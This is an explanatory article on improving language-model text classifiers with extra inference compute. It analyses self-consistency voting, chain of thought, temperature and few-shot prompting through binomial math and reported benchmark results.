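# Self-consistency voting and few-shot prompting for language-model classifiers: when extra inference compute raises accuracy

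## What is a language-model classifier, and where can extra compute go?

A language-model classifier is a large language model prompted to choose one label from a fixed set for each input. Given any text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by picking one token after another. If the text is a customer's review followed by a question asking whether the review is positive or negative, the next token can serve as the label. The same approach can be used to sort bank customers' messages by intent, flag abusive posts, check claims against evidence and pick the better of two chatbot answers.

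Prompting a language model to classify text is attractive because it requires no training. Cook and Song (2026) acknowledge in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* that a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled data often still classifies better. But fine-tuning requires labelled data, and more of it whenever the labels change.

Developers who want more accuracy without training can use more computation at inference, when the model answers. They can put worked examples in the prompt, have the model write out its reasoning before the label, or sample several answers and take the majority. These methods can be combined, and they differ widely in how much computation they need.

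### One review, one label

Here is a prompt for an invented review of a phone:

> Decide whether the review is positive or negative. Answer with one word.
> Review: The screen is gorgeous and it arrived a day early. It went back to the shop on Friday.
> Label:

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.54 as the next token and "negative" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over everything else, such as "mixed" or "The". (These numbers are invented too.) The first two figures are the label probabilities. Dropping the other tokens and rescaling turns them into 0.60 and 0.40. The classifier then returns the most probable label, a rule that Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write as

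$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the whole prompt, review included, and *Y* is the set of labels. This is direct answering: the model outputs the label at once, with no reasoning before it. In this case the answer is "positive", which is wrong, since the buyer took the phone back.

A model with no constraint on its output may reply with a full sentence, and other code then has to find the label in it. Cook and Song search for the longest labels first, so that they don't count "very positive" as "positive". Another remedy is to block every token that does not continue a permitted label.

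Labels of several tokens are harder to score. In a five-grade sentiment dataset that Cook and Song use, "very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token, so the first token doesn't distinguish these opposite labels. The probability of the full label "very positive" is the probability of "very" times the probability of "positive" given "very". Longer labels multiply more factors below one, so some scoring rules correct for length. Single-letter labels avoid these problems, but switching to them lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average in Cook and Song's tests of open-weight models.

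The wording of the labels can also vary. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that get no training examples, turns each label into a sentence, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive", and gives language models those sentences as multiple-choice options.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

Always taking the most probable next token is greedy decoding, and it gives the same output every time, or nearly. The alternative is to sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how much sampled outputs vary. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *u<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing that token is

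$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 the phone review's probabilities stay at 0.60 and 0.40. Lowering *T* to 0.5 widens the gap between them, giving 0.69 and 0.31, and raising it to 2 narrows the gap, giving 0.55 and 0.45. As *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Commercial services do not always give the same answer when a prompt is repeated. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models for a binary verdict on 100 moral dilemmas, three times each, with reasoning off and on. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict changed between repeats on up to 7 of the 100 dilemmas, and some variation remained even at temperature 0.

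### Examples, reasoning and votes

Few-shot prompting puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, ahead of the input:

> Review: Ugly box, lovely headphones. Label: positive
> Review: The battery lasted all day, once. Label: negative
> Review: The screen is gorgeous and it arrived a day early. It went back to the shop on Friday. Label:

A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, and one with hundreds or more is many-shot. Adding examples changes only the text from which the model predicts the next token, not the model's parameters. The second example, which reads as praise until its last word, might be enough to raise the probability of "negative" above one half.

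A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The usual trigger is an extra line such as "Let's think step by step", though few-shot examples that contain their own reasoning also work. For the phone, the output might run:

> The reviewer praises the screen and the delivery. But the phone went back to the shop within days, which suggests the buyer did not want to keep it. Label: negative

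Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, describe the change as replacing the direct step from text to label with two steps, from text to reasoning and then from text plus reasoning to label. The label now depends on the reasoning the model happens to write, so a mistake in that reasoning is likely to make the label wrong.

Many recent models are trained to reason at length without any such line in the prompt. Thinking mode, the setting that turns this on, does not produce a standard amount of reasoning. With thinking on at fairly light settings, Madur counted an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84 for GPT-5.5, 532 for Gemini 3 Flash, 912 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B on the same questions.

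Some models still reason at their lowest reasoning setting. On Gemini 3 Flash, that setting allows a little reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias at different reasoning budgets, found that DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking variant of Qwen3 kept reasoning at a budget of zero. It therefore compared them with sibling models that do not reason, so the weights differed as well as the reasoning. Turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a cleaner test. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) does this for sentiment analysis and reports the results separately from comparisons between base models and versions distilled for reasoning.

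The vote came from a team at Google. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to reason, sampled many outputs where earlier work had decoded one greedily, and returned the most frequent answer. Each sampled chain of thought, together with the answer it ends in, is a reasoning path. Five paths for the phone might go like this:

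1. Praise for the screen, then a return, so the buyer was unhappy. Negative.
2. Two compliments and no complaint. Positive.
3. People take back phones they do not want. Negative.
4. A gorgeous screen and early delivery outweigh the rest. Positive.
5. It went back for a refund or a repair, and either is bad news. Negative.

"Negative" wins by three to two, a vote share of 0.6. In general, with *N* sampled answers *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>N</sub>*, self-consistency returns

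$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_i = y)$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if answer *i* equals *y* and 0 otherwise. Every path counts the same. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each path by its probability, adjusted for length, and got almost identical accuracy, because the model rated its paths as about equally likely.

The rule uses only each path's final label and ignores the reasoning that led to it. One example from Wang and colleagues is the yes/no question of whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Greedy decoding on PaLM-540B, a Google model, produced "yes". Two sampled paths reached the correct "no", one of them using slightly wrong population figures. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 paths per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, but they advised starting with 5 or 10 because accuracy usually levelled off quickly.

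Cook and Song tested voting on labels without reasoning by drawing 10 direct answers per input at temperature 0.5. Averaged over nine models and five datasets, accuracy was 72.4%, the same as with a single greedy answer, and macro-F1 (defined below) was also unchanged. This is roughly what we should expect. If a model gives two labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, a majority vote over enough draws will return the more probable label, which greedy decoding already picks. Self-consistency can give a different label from the direct answer because each path generates new reasoning before choosing a label.

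### Which tokens each option adds

Zou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *TestNUC*, divide these methods into those that act on the input, by adding to the prompt, and those that act on the output, by sampling several answers and combining them. A chain of thought also lengthens the output, but within a single answer. Rough counts for the phone review show the difference:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens |
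|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 40 | 1 |
| Direct answering with eight short examples | 160 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 45 | 35 |
| Self-consistency, 10 paths | 45, read once or ten times | 350 |

Input and output tokens require different amounts of processing. A model reads its whole input in one parallel pass but writes its output one token at a time, and Xiao and Zhu judge the writing to be more demanding in most cases. Zou and colleagues consider added input more demanding because its computation grows with the square of the number of added tokens. Which is more demanding probably depends on prompt length, since this quadratic growth matters for hundreds of examples but hardly at all for eight. Examples also have the advantage that, if every prompt opens with the same ones, the system can store its work on that opening and reuse it for the next review. It can't save work this way across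 ten different chains of thought.

Guo and colleagues count input and output tokens together. By that count, many of the reasoning strategies they tested, including self-consistency, used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct answering. The three options can also be combined, as in the original self-consistency experiments, which used four to eight worked examples in the prompt, reasoning in every answer and 40 answers per question.

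### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right label. It can flatter a classifier when one label is rare. Suppose the phone shop also wants to know which reviews report a safety hazard, and that 50 out of 1,000 do:

| | Review reports a hazard | Review reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "hazard" | 40 | 38 |
| Classifier answers "no hazard" | 10 | 912 |

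Accuracy is (40 + 912) / 1,000, or 95.2%. A classifier that answered "no hazard" every time would score 95.0% and be useless.

Recall is the share of real hazards that the classifier catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless reviews that set off an alarm, 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 40 of 78, or 51%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.63 for the hazard label and 0.97 for "no hazard". Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. It is 0.80 for this classifier and 0.49 for the one that never raises an alarm.

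Accuracy and macro-F1 also differ on real data. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label tweets as sarcastic or not by direct answering, its accuracy was 82.8% and its macro-F1 was 75.0%.

The usual metric for safety screening is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The operator sets a threshold on a score, such as the label probability or the vote share, to keep false alarms below a stated rate, then measures what fraction of true cases the classifier catches. This requires a score with enough distinct values, and ten votes can produce only eleven different vote shares for "hazard".

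### What counts as classification

The basic classification task is sorting text into categories, with as few as two labels or as many as the 151 in one of Cook and Song's datasets. Answering a multiple-choice question is also classification, with the option letters as labels. So is making a yes/no judgment, such as whether one sentence follows from another or whether a request is safe to answer. In pairwise judging, the model reads two responses to the same question and says which is better, so the labels are "first" and "second".

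Unlike a classification task, a mathematics problem with a free numerical answer comes with no list of candidate answers. Much of the early evidence for voting comes from such problems, so they remain a useful comparison. But a gain from voting on them may not carry over to reviews, because a wrong numerical answer can be almost any number, while the only wrong label for the phone review is "positive".

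## Why should a vote among a model's own answers help?

When an input has two possible labels, the effect of voting depends on the probability *p* that a single sampled answer is correct. If *p* is above one half, most samples will tend to be right, so a majority vote over several is more likely to be correct than any one of them, whereas if *p* is below one half, the vote is more likely to be wrong. Voting therefore helps a classifier on some inputs and hurts it on others, and the overall effect depends on how many inputs have *p* above or below one half, and by how much.

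### The binomial formula

With an odd number of votes *N*, the majority is correct when at least (*N* + 1)/2 of the samples are correct. The number of correct samples follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of a correct majority is

$$P_N(p) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

For five votes this is the chance of five, four or three correct answers. At *p* = 0.6 the three terms are 0.078, 0.259 and 0.346, which add up to 0.683. Other values work out as follows:

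| *p* (one vote) | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 41 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.903 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.097 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

Two extra votes can change the result only if the existing votes are split as closely as possible, with one side ahead by a single vote. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses this to write the effect of each added pair as

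$$P_{N+2}(p) - P_N(p) = \binom{N}{(N+1)/2}\,[p(1-p)]^{(N+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so on a single input each extra pair of votes raises accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second. Each pair also changes accuracy less than the one before. At *p* = 0.6, the first extra pair adds 4.8 percentage points, the second 3.5 and the third 2.8. If a coin flip breaks ties on a two-label task, an even number of votes is only as accurate as the odd number just below it, so ten votes are no better than nine.

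The formula assumes that the votes are independent once the input is fixed, and this assumption holds up well for answers from one model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007. Pooled over all the problems, two attempts at the same problem tended to succeed or fail together (a correlation of 0.40) because some problems are harder than others. So *p* differs between inputs, but the draws for any one input behave like independent flips of the same biased coin.

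### What the vote converges on

As the number of votes grows, the vote share of each label approaches the probability that the model gives that label in one sample. The label with the highest probability must eventually lead, whether or not it is correct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved the consequence for a whole dataset of *m* inputs with correct answers *y<sub>i</sub>*:

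$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left(y_i = \arg\max_{a} P(a \mid x_i)\right)$$

As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of inputs on which the model's most frequent answer is right. More votes can't raise this limit. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting, in which the label with the most votes wins even without a majority, a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most frequent answer.

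In each of two invented sets of 100 inputs, 60 inputs have *p* = 0.9 and 15 have *p* = 0.2. The other 25 have *p* = 0.6 in the first set and *p* = 0.4 in the second.

| Votes | 25 inputs at 0.6 | 25 inputs at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| 41 | 82.6% | 62.4% |
| Limit | 85% | 60% |

A single sample is right on well over half of the inputs in both sets, but voting eventually raises accuracy by 13 points in one and lowers it by 7 in the other. In the second set, accuracy rises at first because the 60 easy inputs gain nearly all they can within five votes, which outweighs the losses elsewhere. After that, the 25 inputs with a 0.4 chance of a correct sample keep getting worse. Liu shows that, in general, the closer this chance is to one half, the longer accuracy on the input keeps changing as votes are added, so inputs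 near one half determine whether overall accuracy later rises or falls. A developer who sees an improvement with three votes can't conclude that nine would be better.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how voting will affect results. In one of Liu's examples, single-sample accuracy is 75% because the model always gets three quarters of the inputs right and always gets the rest wrong, so no number of votes changes the result. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if each member is right more often than not. But it requires *p* to be above one half on the question being voted on, so an average above one half isn't enough.

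A correct answer among the samples also doesn't help the vote unless it is the most common one. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, at least one of 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote returned the correct answer on only 45%. A reliable checker, such as a test suite for code, could pick out correct answers that the vote misses. With two labels, having the correct one among the samples is nearly useless, because any samples that disagree must include it.

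### Why voting over direct answers gains nothing

A majority vote over enough direct answers returns the same label as greedy decoding. For single-token labels this holds at any temperature, because dividing every raw score by the same *T* doesn't change their order. If the *p* values in the two sets above were label probabilities from direct answering, greedy decoding would score 85% on the first set and 60% on the second without any voting.

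A vote with few samples only approximates this. The phone review has label probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so a vote over five draws at temperature 1 would return greedy decoding's answer 68% of the time, and a vote over ten draws at temperature 0.5 would return it 89% of the time. This agrees with Cook and Song's finding that ten sampled labels gave the same average accuracy as one greedy label. The baseline matters because a vote over direct answers can beat a single random draw (77% against 72% in the first set) and still fall short of greedy decoding.

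When a provider hides the label probabilities, the vote share across repeated draws can be used to estimate them. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) describes labelling every text three times at temperature 0.7 and treating disagreement as a sign of an unclear case. If the probabilities were available, a single call would give the same information more precisely.

Greedy decoding and voting can choose different labels when a label is longer than one token. Suppose a five-grade sentiment classifier gives "very" a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "neutral" 0.35, and that after "very" it gives "positive" 0.55 and "negative" 0.45. Greedy decoding writes "very positive", although that label has a probability of 0.22 and "neutral" is more likely. A vote over enough samples would choose "neutral". Multiplying the token probabilities for each label would give the same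 answer without sampling.

It also matters that the model starts its output with its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied models judging which of two responses is better. Three Qwen3 judges opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On such pairs, forcing a verdict from the first token mostly selected whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses changed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished writing. Even so, forcing the verdict changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions.

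### Summing over reasoning paths

Reasoning breaks the equivalence because many different paths can end in the same label. The probability of a label is then a sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid r, x)$$

where *r* is a chain of thought. Statisticians call this marginalising over *r*, and Wang and colleagues presented the vote as a way of doing it. With direct answering there is no *r*, and the model computes *P*(*a* | *x*) in a single pass. With reasoning, the number of possible paths is far too large to add up, so sampling is the practical way to find out which label has the largest total.

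Greedy decoding doesn't compute this total. It follows one path, and the label at the end of that path need not be the most probable label overall. Suppose that the phone review admits four lines of reasoning, that the first word settles which one the model follows, and that each leads to a fixed label:

| Line of reasoning | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two compliments, no complaint | 0.30 | positive |
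| The buyer wanted a refund | 0.25 | negative |
| People keep phones they like | 0.25 | negative |
| It needed a repair within days | 0.20 | negative |

Greedy decoding takes the first line and answers "positive". Sampling at temperature 1 gives "negative" 70% of the time, so a vote will probably return "negative", and almost certainly will with enough samples. Self-consistency can improve on greedy decoding only when the two methods give different answers, as they do here.

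Temperature can now change the winner too, because lowering it favours the most probable path, whatever its label. At temperature 0.2, the first line's probability rises to 0.52, and the vote converges on "positive". At temperature 0, every sample is identical, so self-consistency does not help with greedy decoding, as *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) points out.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the label with the largest total is correct. If the labels in the table were swapped, the vote would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wang and colleagues relied on the hypothesis that correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than incorrect paths do. Whether that holds is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how many wrong answers are available.

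Reasoning can also reduce the variation among the sampled answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges' score distributions often become more concentrated after a chain of thought. If nearly every reasoning path for an input ends in the same label, the vote will return that label and the extra samples are wasted.

### Why few labels weaken the method

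The correct answer to a mathematics problem can win with a small share of the votes if the wrong votes are split among many different numbers. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% accuracy. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones the model usually got wrong, but its wrong answers varied so much that none was more common than the right one.

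In a two-label task, all wrong paths give the same answer, so the hypothesis that they disagree with one another is false. Self-consistency then helps only if *p*, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, is above one half.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example that isolates the effect of agreement among wrong answers. A model has answered a question 20 times, eight of them correctly, and a vote uses nine of those answers chosen at random. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. With two labels, the wrong answers must all be the same. With four labels, the best case under their method is for the wrong answers to split evenly among the three wrong labels, and the vote is then right 70.3% of the time.

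With four labels, the vote can converge on the correct label even if the model is wrong on nearly two samples in three. This happens, for example, if the correct label has a probability of 0.35 and the wrong labels have 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18. If one wrong label has 0.45 and the other two have 0.10 each, the vote converges on the label with 0.45. Liu calculates a similar example with three labels and three votes. When the correct label has a probability of 0.40, voting raises accuracy to 0.424 if the errors split evenly between the wrong labels and lowers it to 0.352 if they all go to one. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

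Real errors are usually closer to the bad case than the number of options would suggest. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B, which can run with thinking mode on or off from the same weights:

| Benchmark | Possible answers | Thinking off | Thinking on |
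|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | open-ended | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AMC (mathematics) | open-ended | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | open-ended | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

For a two-label task the figure would be 1. If errors were spread evenly, it would be 0.33 with four options and 0.11 with ten. The measured values are much higher, and the value for the ten-option benchmark is barely lower than for the four-option one, so most of the errors must fall on one tempting wrong option. A classifier with 151 intents probably has the same problem whenever two intents are similar. The figure rose with thinking mode in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. So on inputs that a reasoning model still gets wrong, its mistakes are harder to outvote. *When Self-Consistency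 Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA Diamond problems for two small models.

### How many votes a narrow margin needs

The number of votes required depends on the gap between the two leading labels. Let their probabilities be *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. The difference between their vote shares has an average of *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> and a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of *N*. For the leader to come out ahead of that rival 95% of the time, the average has to be about 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives

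$$N \approx \frac{2.7\,[\,p_1 + p_2 - (p_1-p_2)^2\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. With two labels, *p* = 0.6 gives a gap of 0.2 and requires about 65 votes. It takes about 15 votes at 0.7, about 270 at 0.55, and nearly 7,000 at 0.51. The four-label case above, where 0.35 leads 0.25, needs about 160 votes to put the leading label ahead of its nearest rival, ignoring the other two labels.

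Published estimates are higher. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives about 4 divided by the squared gap, or 100 votes at *p* = 0.6. A bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), which holds for any number of labels, would require 150. The estimates have different safety margins, but all depend on the square of the gap.

This explains why accuracy curves flatten early. Five votes almost settle the inputs at 0.9, while inputs near one half need hundreds or thousands. In the first set of 100 inputs, the first four extra votes add 5.4 points and the next 36 add 5.2. Bay and Yearick's curve had levelled off by about 64 samples. A curve can flatten before the vote has found the model's leading answer on every input, because accuracy on the undecided inputs may be changing too slowly to see, or gains on some may be cancelling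 losses on others.

How fast accuracy on a dataset approaches its limit depends on how many inputs are close to a tie. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed dataset, the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. But if the values of *p* are spread continuously across one half, Liu shows that the guarantee weakens to a gap proportional to one over the square root of the number of votes, so halving the gap could take four times as many votes.

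### Voting as an estimate of the model's answer distribution

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, treat self-consistency as a sampling problem. The model, prompt and temperature determine the probability of each answer. The vote shares estimate those probabilities from random draws (a Monte Carlo estimate), and self-consistency returns the answer with the largest share. Li and colleagues call the underlying probabilities the "true" distribution, but they describe only how likely the model is to give each answer, so the most probable answer can still be wrong.

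One test of this account used a large sample to stand in for the model's full distribution of answers, then checked how often smaller votes picked the same most common answer. As the number of samples grew, the match rate rose towards 100% and accuracy rose too. The rise in the match rate is almost mathematically guaranteed. The rise in accuracy is more informative because it shows that, on these problems, the model's most common answer was right more often than a typical sample.

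Their temperature experiments show an effect that the binomial formula leaves out. As temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the accuracy that voting converged to increased, often peaking near a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures also needed more samples to converge, so the best temperature was lower when there were only a few samples. Temperature therefore changed the answer distribution itself as well as the noise in estimating it, as we should expect when an answer's probability is a sum over reasoning paths. The choice of temperature mattered a great deal for some models. With 40 votes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 72.2% across ten temperatures and reached 78.6% at the best one, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 95.4% and reached 96.2%.

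Li and colleagues then adjusted the temperature during sampling, lowering it when the top two answers were close and raising it when one was far ahead. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the 40-vote average from 72.2% to 74.1%, but the best result only from 78.6% to 79.5%. Across their 15 models, the method mostly protected against a badly chosen starting temperature.

All of these experiments used mathematics problems, and the threshold for trusting a lead would need changing for a classifier. Li and colleagues compare the lead with 1.16 divided by the square root of *N*, which they derive by treating the vote counts of the top two answers as independent. With two labels, every vote for one is a vote lost to the other, which makes the lead noisier. The threshold should then be about 1.64 divided by the square root of *N*, so a lead of a given size needs twice as many votes to pass it.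 There is less evidence on temperature in text labelling. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) reports no clear relationship between temperature and performance on seven annotation tasks. That would make sense if the label probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, because changing the temperature would then rarely change the label drawn.

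## How much does voting add on classification tasks?

Self-consistency combines reasoning with voting, so comparing it with direct answering mixes two effects. Scoring a single chain of thought as well separates them. The change from direct answering to the single chain is the effect of reasoning, and the change from there to the vote is the effect of voting. On ordinary text classification, voting usually has a small effect, with a median of 0.6 points across the 45 combinations of model and dataset in the broadest comparison.

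### Inference and yes/no questions in 2022

Wang and colleagues reported all three scores for PaLM-540B on several tasks with fixed labels. In ANLI, e-SNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in BoolQ it answers yes/no questions. They generated the single chain with greedy decoding and took the vote over 40 reasoning paths.

| Task | Direct | One chain | Vote | Effect of reasoning | Effect of voting |
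|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 | −0.3 | +9.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 | −4.8 | +7.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 | −5.7 | +7.2 |
| BoolQ | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 | +2.9 | +4.2 |

Voting was more accurate than a single reasoning chain on every test. On e-SNLI and RTE, however, most of that gain made up for accuracy that a single chain had lost relative to direct answering. Voting over 40 reasoning paths per question beat direct answering by 2.6 points on e-SNLI and 1.5 on RTE. The results on ANLI and BoolQ are better evidence for voting, because reasoning reduced accuracy little or not at all there and voting still added 3 to 10 points.

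On the word problems of GSM8K, voting raised the same model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. That gain of 17.9 points is nearly twice the largest in the table, as we should expect with open-ended answers. Voting can also add a lot when the options are fixed. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 35.8% to 48.3%.

Voting added little accuracy when the model was close to guessing. UL2-20B, the smallest model in the study, scored 50.4% on yes/no questions about coin flips with one reasoning chain and 50.5% with voting. On StrategyQA, another yes/no set, voting raised UL2-20B from 53.3% to 54.9% and PaLM-540B from 75.3% to 81.6%.

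### Nine models on five datasets

These 2022 models are long out of date. Guo and colleagues ran a much broader comparison between December 2025 and February 2026 and published it in March 2026. They mention ten models in the abstract but list and report results for only nine.

The paper calls two of the five datasets objective. AG News sorts news articles into four topics, and TREC-QC sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer expected. The paper calls the other three subjective, and each has two labels. SST-2 classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, SemEval 2018 Task 3 classifies tweets as ironic or not, and iSarcasmEval classifies tweets as sarcastic or not.

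All the main results are zero-shot, with temperature 0.9 and a reported five runs per configuration. Besides direct answering, a single chain of thought and self-consistency, the paper tests four other strategies:

- Tree of thought branches at each reasoning step and keeps the most promising branches.
- Graph of thought also lets branches merge.
- Bagging of cues votes over short, independent fragments of reasoning.
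- Long chain of thought allows up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning instead of 512.

The paper doesn't state the number of votes. On AG News, voting used roughly 4 to 8 times as many tokens as a single chain, depending on the model, so there were probably about five votes.

The next two tables give macro-F1 for direct answering, one chain and the vote, in that order. The first covers the small models:

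| Model | AG News | TREC-QC | SST-2 | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 82.8 / 86.7 / 86.6 | 85.4 / 84.0 / 82.9 | 92.8 / 93.3 / 93.8 | 66.7 / 65.9 / 71.2 | 51.7 / 52.0 / 57.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 74.3 / 77.9 / 79.6 | 67.4 / 61.5 / 70.5 | 91.0 / 91.1 / 90.4 | 40.4 / 60.1 / 53.7 | 28.6 / 47.3 / 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 80.9 / 81.5 / 80.6 | 82.9 / 71.5 / 82.9 | 91.2 / 90.9 / 92.6 | 70.2 / 62.0 / 66.0 | 62.1 / 52.2 / 55.1 |
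| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 78.3 / 83.9 / 82.0 | 81.8 / 76.0 / 79.7 | 92.9 / 90.6 / 91.9 | 44.0 / 66.1 / 75.1 | 32.0 / 53.0 / 61.2 |

The second covers the large models, all released in 2025:

| Model | AG News | TREC-QC | SST-2 | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 / 84.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 86.9 / 87.8 | 94.0 / 94.1 / 95.4 | 71.5 / 76.4 / 71.9 | 53.7 / 60.6 / 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 / 86.7 / 87.8 | 92.6 / 92.3 / 92.8 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.5 | 85.9 / 86.0 / 86.5 | 75.0 / 75.3 / 75.9 |
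| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 / 84.7 / 84.4 | 85.8 / 86.1 / 83.9 | 94.4 / 94.3 / 94.0 | 79.3 / 74.8 / 78.6 | 67.0 / 64.9 / 67.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 84.8 / 86.9 / 87.2 | 88.2 / 88.7 / 90.1 | 94.7 / 93.7 / 94.5 | 71.6 / 70.8 / 70.9 | 56.4 / 57.2 / 56.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 / 88.6 / 88.6 | 88.4 / 89.5 / 89.6 | 94.8 / 94.6 / 95.2 | 79.0 / 77.1 / 80.5 | 61.9 / 62.5 / 67.4 |

The vote scored higher than a single chain in 32 of the 45 cases. The average gain was 2.2 points for the small models and 0.6 for the large ones.

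Voting helped most clearly for GPT-4o-mini on sarcasm, where reasoning alone added 0.3 points and the vote added another 5.5. Qwen3-Max shows the same pattern on sarcasm, with 0.6 points from reasoning and 4.9 from the vote. For GPT-5.2, voting made little difference on any task, adding 0.2 to 1.1 points.

On TREC-QC, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 85.4 with direct answering to 84.0 with reasoning and 82.9 with voting. Gemma-3-4B gained almost 20 points on irony from reasoning, then lost 6.4 of them with voting. A developer who compared only direct answering with voting would see a 13-point gain and might credit it to voting. Voting also hurt a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which lost 4.6 points on irony.

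Llama-3.1-8B on TREC-QC shows an extreme form of the 2022 pattern. Reasoning lowered its accuracy by 11.4 points and voting recovered the full loss, so the two together only matched direct answering while using many times the compute.

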